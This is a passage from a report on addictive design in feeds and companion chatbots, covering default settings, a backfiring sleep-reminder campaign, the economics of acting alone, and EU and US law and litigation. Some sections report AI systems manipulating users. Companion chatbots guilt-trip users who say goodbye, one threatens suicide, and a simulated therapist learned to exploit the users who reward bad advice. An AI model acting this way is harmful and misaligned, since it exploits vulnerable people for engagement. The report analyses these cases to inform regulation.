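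Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary users of one sec mainly apply it to social media. People who download such tools usually already want to cut down. Someone who has never thought about their use will not install one, so these tools can help many more people if phones come with them installed and switched on.

### Defaults, alerts and goodbyes

The default setting greatly affected how many Instagram users had like counts hidden. According to a 2021 internal document that Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, only 0.72% of people hid the counts when they had to choose to. When Instagram hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

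The same figures imply that about two-thirds of people turned the counts back on, so most users seem to want them. Hiding them also had little benefit. Instagram's own test found that it reduced reports of negative social comparison by only 2%, and found no change in wellbeing. Making a feature the default can therefore get many more people to use it without making it useful.

On most of the platforms at the workshop, only a few per cent of people used any ranking control apart from the follow button. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold through changes such as making them easier to find. Companies should expect almost nobody to benefit from a protective setting that is off by default and several menus deep.

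Notifications can do less harm if they arrive in batches. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. Those who received batches three times a day felt more attentive, in a better mood and more in control of their phones. Those who received none got few of these benefits and felt more anxious and more afraid of missing out. A fixed schedule would also prevent an app from timing each alert for when a user is most likely to give in.

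For companion chatbots, the equivalent change is to accept a user's goodbye, as Flourish already does. Judging by De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a company that made this change would lose at most about 80 seconds of conversation per goodbye. It might also gain by dropping the needy and forceful replies, which made people want to quit. The experiment could not show whether a chatbot that accepts goodbyes keeps more users over a year.

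### The sleep reminders that increased late-night use

A well-meant change can fail if the recommender system keeps learning from how people respond to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a week-long campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of less than 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform raised these clips' ranking scores between one and five in the morning for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once they had been shown a reminder.

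The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more between one and five in the morning, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that those people liked them. The reminders produced new data about them, the recommender learned from it, and their feeds became more appealing. For weeks, games, anime and sport took up a larger share of the feed, and news and books a smaller one. Categories that tended to appear alongside celebrity videos gained the most. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, stayed the same.

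This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the retraining from its apparent results rather than observing it inside the system. Some details fit it poorly. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share of games rose by 3.9%. Only 18.5% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, a single short clip nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the boost, which would be a surprisingly large effect. Luo and colleagues also can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the platform more.

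Because of the random assignment, the study is still strong evidence that the campaign increased the behaviour it was meant to reduce. The study did not measure sleep or wellbeing, so it does not show that users were worse off, and some may have enjoyed the better-matched videos.

The platform still optimized for engagement, so anything new it learned about users' tastes could help it hold their attention. It might have avoided this by showing the reminder outside the feed or by keeping responses to the reminder out of the training data. Counting how many people watched a reminder would have made the campaign look successful. The platform had to measure late-night use to discover the problem, and it had to continue a comparison for weeks to show that the problem lasted.

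### What it costs, and whether one company can act alone

Some changes have little effect on how long people use a platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that a healthier ranking need not conflict with a business that depends on engagement. However, they measured time only on desktop computers and did not measure advertising revenue.

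Other changes reduce use of a product at first but increase it later. When YouTube moved sensational, tabloid-style videos down its rankings, viewing time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but had recovered and grown after three months. Facebook did the opposite, removing some of its quality measures, such as penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years. Cunningham and colleagues say that companies usually decide whether to launch a change after an experiment lasting one or two weeks. A company that does this will tend to reject changes like YouTube's, even when they would be profitable.

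Changes that greatly reduce use are harder to reconcile with advertising. The chronological feeds that Guess and colleagues tested in 2020 reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. A six-second pause like the Danish one could reduce a platform's viewing time by a third, and the users it helps most may be among the platform's most valuable.

Competition makes such changes harder still. Suppose two similar video apps each earn 10 with autoplay on. If only one of them turns it off, that app earns 7, and its rival earns 12 because some users move there. If both turn it off, each earns 9. An app therefore earns 3 more by keeping autoplay on, whatever its rival does. Suppose instead that users were more satisfied without autoplay and stayed longer, so that each app earned 11 when both turned it off. Both would then gain from changing together, but either could still earn 12 by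 turning autoplay back on alone.

The numbers are invented, but people do switch to other apps, as they did when they left Instagram or set limits on their use. A company that acts alone may therefore lose revenue while its users do much the same thing elsewhere.

Companies that make phones and their operating systems can avoid part of this problem because they can apply a pause or limit to every app at once. Allcott and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require device makers as well as platforms to offer limits, regularly prompt people to set them, or even switch them on by default while letting users change them. Phone makers may lose less than social media companies when people scroll less, although Google, which makes Android, also owns YouTube.

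## What do laws and courts require?

A law can apply to every competitor at once, so an app that turns off autoplay does not lose users to one that leaves it on. In Europe, most of the pressure on companies comes from regulators enforcing general rules, while in the United States it comes mainly from lawsuits.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulative AI, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission published guidelines that same month explaining how it interprets the bans, but they do not bind the courts.

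The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), has three main elements. The first is that the system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. A subliminal technique works below awareness, like an image shown too briefly to notice. According to the guidelines, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody planned it, because a system can learn to manipulate unintentionally, for instance by finding ways to win approval from the people who rate its answers. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist learned to manipulate in a similar way.

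Next, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they would not otherwise have made. Finally, that choice must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. Under the guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and relevant factors include how severe and lasting it is and whether small harms add up.

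Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique it uses. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The guidelines' examples include a game that analyses how individual children play and gives them unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play.

Neither ban clearly covers the two most familiar cases:

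| Element | Feed that keeps an adult watching after midnight | Companion chatbot that begs an adult not to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative technique | Doubtful, if the feed only predicts what the person will watch | Probably, since the plea works through guilt or curiosity |
| Distorted decision | Depends on when the person would otherwise have stopped | Supported by experiments in which such replies prolonged conversations |
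| Significant harm | Possible if the person loses sleep for months | Unlikely from one extra minute, possible if the chatbot displaces friends |
| Protected vulnerability | Not tiredness alone | Not necessarily loneliness |

The last row matters most for companion chatbots. According to the guidelines, loneliness, which anyone may feel, is not necessarily a "specific social or economic situation", though exploiting it could still fall under the first ban. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), when the Act was still a draft, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen objected that it defines vulnerability by group membership, whereas a system that learns from behaviour can find weaknesses particular to one person. Someone who is easy to influence only after a breakup, for example, belongs to no protected group.

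Defining vulnerability by group lets a company know in advance that it must take special care with children. But it fits poorly with the experimental results. Williams and colleagues' chatbot did not need to know users' age or income to identify the 2% who would reward bad advice.

The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. A feature that makes 50 million people each lose ten minutes of sleep may do great damage in total without significantly harming any one of them. Roeingh (2026) adds in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind.

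### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has had more effect on feeds because regulators do not have to prove that a feature manipulated anyone. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. A platform can break the law by failing to investigate a danger or by relying on a safeguard that doesn't work. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

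In an early case, the Commission opened an investigation in April 2024 into TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok suspended the reward programme within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to keep the programme out of the EU. This was an easier concession than changing the main app, which had grown without such rewards.

The Commission had also been investigating TikTok's main app since 2024, and on 6 February 2026 it announced preliminary findings about the app's design. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), criticises infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. It says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also says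 that screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. The Danish competition authority had similarly noted that TikTok's time-limit reminders seemed to have little effect.

The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender system. According to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

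In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission focused on infinite scroll and autoplay, and found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health. Meta must change key features or face a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). A fine of six per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion would be about $12 billion.

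Both sets of findings mainly concern features around the content, while the findings of 6 November 2026 concern how TikTok chooses the content. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image is shown more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

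Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argue that videos that may be harmless individually are harmful when watched by the hundreds in a row. Removing illegal or forbidden posts would therefore not reduce this harm. Similarly, Meta's screening tools missed nearly all the sensitive material in its own study of teenagers.

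According to the Commission, TikTok's attempts to vary the feed are ineffective, refreshing it helps only briefly, and the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while. Kaplan and colleagues' audit partly supports this, because pressing the button did not reliably reduce the number of videos on a topic more than skipping them did.

The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would bring the feed closer to what people want on reflection, but when Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, users saw fewer posts from the other political side. A teenager with an eating disorder might also ask for diet videos.

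TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews. All the findings are preliminary, and the companies can inspect the evidence and respond before the Commission decides whether they broke the law. Outsiders cannot fully judge the November case because officials are keeping some testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. Still, Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the reasoning has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

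### An off switch for adults

Two proposed EU laws would deal with design more directly. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would ban every trader from using online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. According to the blog, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. If they adopt the law, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

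An annex to the proposal lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A companion chatbot that keeps pleading after a user has said goodbye resembles these repeated attempts, but whether the ban would cover it depends on the final wording and the courts. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even when the user buys nothing. This matters for feeds because consumer law has traditionally focused on purchases.

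The proposal mainly requires an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks. The Commission considered requiring these features to be off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves too much of the work to users. She fears a repeat of cookie banners, which many companies made so tiresome that people blamed the privacy rules.

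Instagram's experience with like counts supports her view that defaults matter, because far more people kept the counts hidden when that was the default than chose to hide them. The Commission's worry about consumers' experience also has some basis, because most people turned the counts back on. For autoplay, a default of "off" would at least test whether people want it enough to switch it on.

The proposal also changes the test for vulnerability. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not only from belonging to a category such as the elderly. This partly answers Cohen's objection to the AI Act. But the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary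 late-night tiredness probably would not. The Commission's preferred option also included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising omits it.

The other proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, covers minors. It would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this ban came directly from the TikTok investigation. The word "solely" could weaken it considerably, because a platform might add one survey-based prediction to its scoring rule, give it a tiny weight, and claim to comply.

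### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The damages came to $6 million. The jury had to decide whether the products had harmed her, which the average effects in large experiments cannot settle. Because the verdict concerns one person, it is poor evidence about how many others the products have harmed.

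A New Mexico jury found against Meta in the same month and imposed $375 million in penalties under the state's consumer protection law. A later order in the case came to $567 million. The case was largely about sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms and what the company had told the public about safety, so the verdict is less relevant to compulsive use than the one in Los Angeles.

Meta then reached a much larger settlement. On 26 August 2026, about a week into a federal trial in Oakland, state attorneys general announced that it had agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to resolve claims by 47 states, as reported by Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. The deal still needed the court's approval at the time. For users under 18, its terms include:

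- a hard cap on daily use, with pauses
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays
- stronger age checks and parental controls
- limits on like counts and other features that encourage social comparison
- an independent auditor, who will assess whether Meta carries out the changes and whether they work

The evidence for these measures varies. Limits and pauses have reduced use in experiments, although the Danish trial found no improvement in teenagers' wellbeing. Hiding like counts barely affected social comparison in Instagram's own test. None of the terms that Ortutay and Chan describe would require Meta to stop ranking posts by predicted engagement, so the ranking could still encourage people to use all the time the cap allows.

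The payments of $1.7 billion a year equal about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Unusually, Meta will release 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar measures, including a one-hour daily limit and a block at night, and together pay the same amount. If Meta acted alone, teenagers who reached their limit on Instagram could switch to TikTok. The condition addresses this problem and also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

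The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had deliberately designed its products to addict children. Meta said it was building on its "longstanding efforts" to support parents and teenagers.

### Free speech and Section 230

American platforms have two main legal defences. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for material that other people post. The First Amendment protects free speech, which can include a company's choices about what to publish.

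Both defences rest on reasonable concerns. A newspaper also arranges stories to hold readers' attention, and a government that could punish "addictive" publishing might use that power against publications it disliked. If platforms were liable for every harmful post a user watched, they might remove much lawful speech to be safe.

The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over the product's design. Infinite scroll works the same way whether it loads cookery videos or political speeches. But in practice, it is hard to separate the feature from its content, because people scroll to see the content.

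Judges have differed on which claims about platform design can proceed. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge who later oversaw the Oakland trial, considered the alleged defects one by one. She held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds, the lack of default time limits, and the use of algorithms to increase engagement, because these concerned how platforms publish other people's material. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, the lack of tools for users to limit their own time, and obstacles to deleting an account.

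Her ruling protected some of the features most closely linked to compulsive use. Carolyn Kuhl, the California state judge in charge of the Los Angeles cases, instead held that a company could be liable for harm from a feature such as infinite scroll, even though other people's content kept the user scrolling. Kuhl's ruling helps explain how the Los Angeles case reached a jury.

Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok appealed against the federal ruling, arguing that Section 230 gave them immunity. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the appeal. Thousands of lawsuits can therefore proceed, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The plaintiffs must still prove that the design harmed them before the companies can be held liable.

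Appeals courts also disagree about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous "challenge". The Third Circuit held that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 did cover Facebook's ranking of posts.

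If a company's recommendations are its own speech, it may lose the protection of Section 230 but gain a stronger claim under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has not settled how strong that claim is. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a platform's enforcement of its own content standards as expression, but expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. A feed designed to maximize engagement comes close to that description, because it ranks posts by how users are likely to respond rather than by what the company wants to say.

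State laws raise the same questions. California's SB 976 restricts "addictive feeds" for minors. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of it stand for the time being, reasoning that whether an algorithm expresses a message depends on the facts of each platform. But it blocked the requirement to hide like counts from minors by default, which it considered a restriction on the content of speech. Meta has now agreed to limits on like counts in a settlement, which can include terms that a legislature might not be able to impose, because the company consents to them.

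An American version of the EU's November demands on TikTok would probably meet stronger objections than a time limit, which applies whatever someone is watching. A rule against long runs of videos about sadness, by contrast, depends on what the videos are about.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires crisis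 procedures and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human.

An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision, so the final law does not specifically ban a chatbot from answering a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?"

Reminders seem unlikely to make up for this. Someone who chats for two hours every night would never reach the three-hour mark. Many users also already know that the companion is a machine, including the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study whose companion threatened suicide.

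The EU's proposed KIDS Act would require companion chatbots accessible to minors, and many general ones, to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a dependency that emerges only over time. A test lasting one conversation could catch a chatbot that clings when the user says goodbye, but not one that gradually replaces the user's other friends. The rule also doesn't define how much warmth is too much for a lonely fourteen-year-old.

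Courts have begun to consider the same harms. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense relationship with a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the case and said she was not yet prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court ruled on the question in her case.

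In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats with its characters. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy usually pauses lawsuits and leaves people with claims competing for whatever money remains, so the threat of damages may do little to restrain a small company with few assets.

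It also puts users' conversations up for sale. Forty-two attorneys general objected, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). When Character.AI announced the result of the December auction, it said the buyer would receive user data along with the platform, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. Years of intimate messages would help a buyer make a companion harder to leave.

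### Has any rule reduced harm?

There is little evidence yet on whether the rules work, partly because most are new or not yet in force. Australia has barred under-16s from having social media accounts since December 2025. Three months later, Verfassungsblog's contributors thought it far too soon to tell whether the ban was effective.

In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days, but Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed billions of hours of play and found no evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data covered players of all ages, so they could have missed a fall among children. Children may also have used adults' accounts, which would be a problem for any time limit that depends on knowing a user's age.

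The Meta settlement could produce better evidence, because the auditor has to assess whether the changes work. That would require knowing what would have happened without them. Meta could introduce the daily cap in different places at randomly chosen times, then compare teenagers' sleep, mood and use of other apps. Counting how many teenagers reach the cap would show only that it was operating.

TikTok already has a comparison of this kind. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to Martin, an internal TikTok review found that he had been in a control group, the roughly 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This does not show that the changes would have saved him, but comparing that group with other users could show whether the changes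 reduced exposure, and perhaps harm. A regulator could require TikTok to hand over the results.
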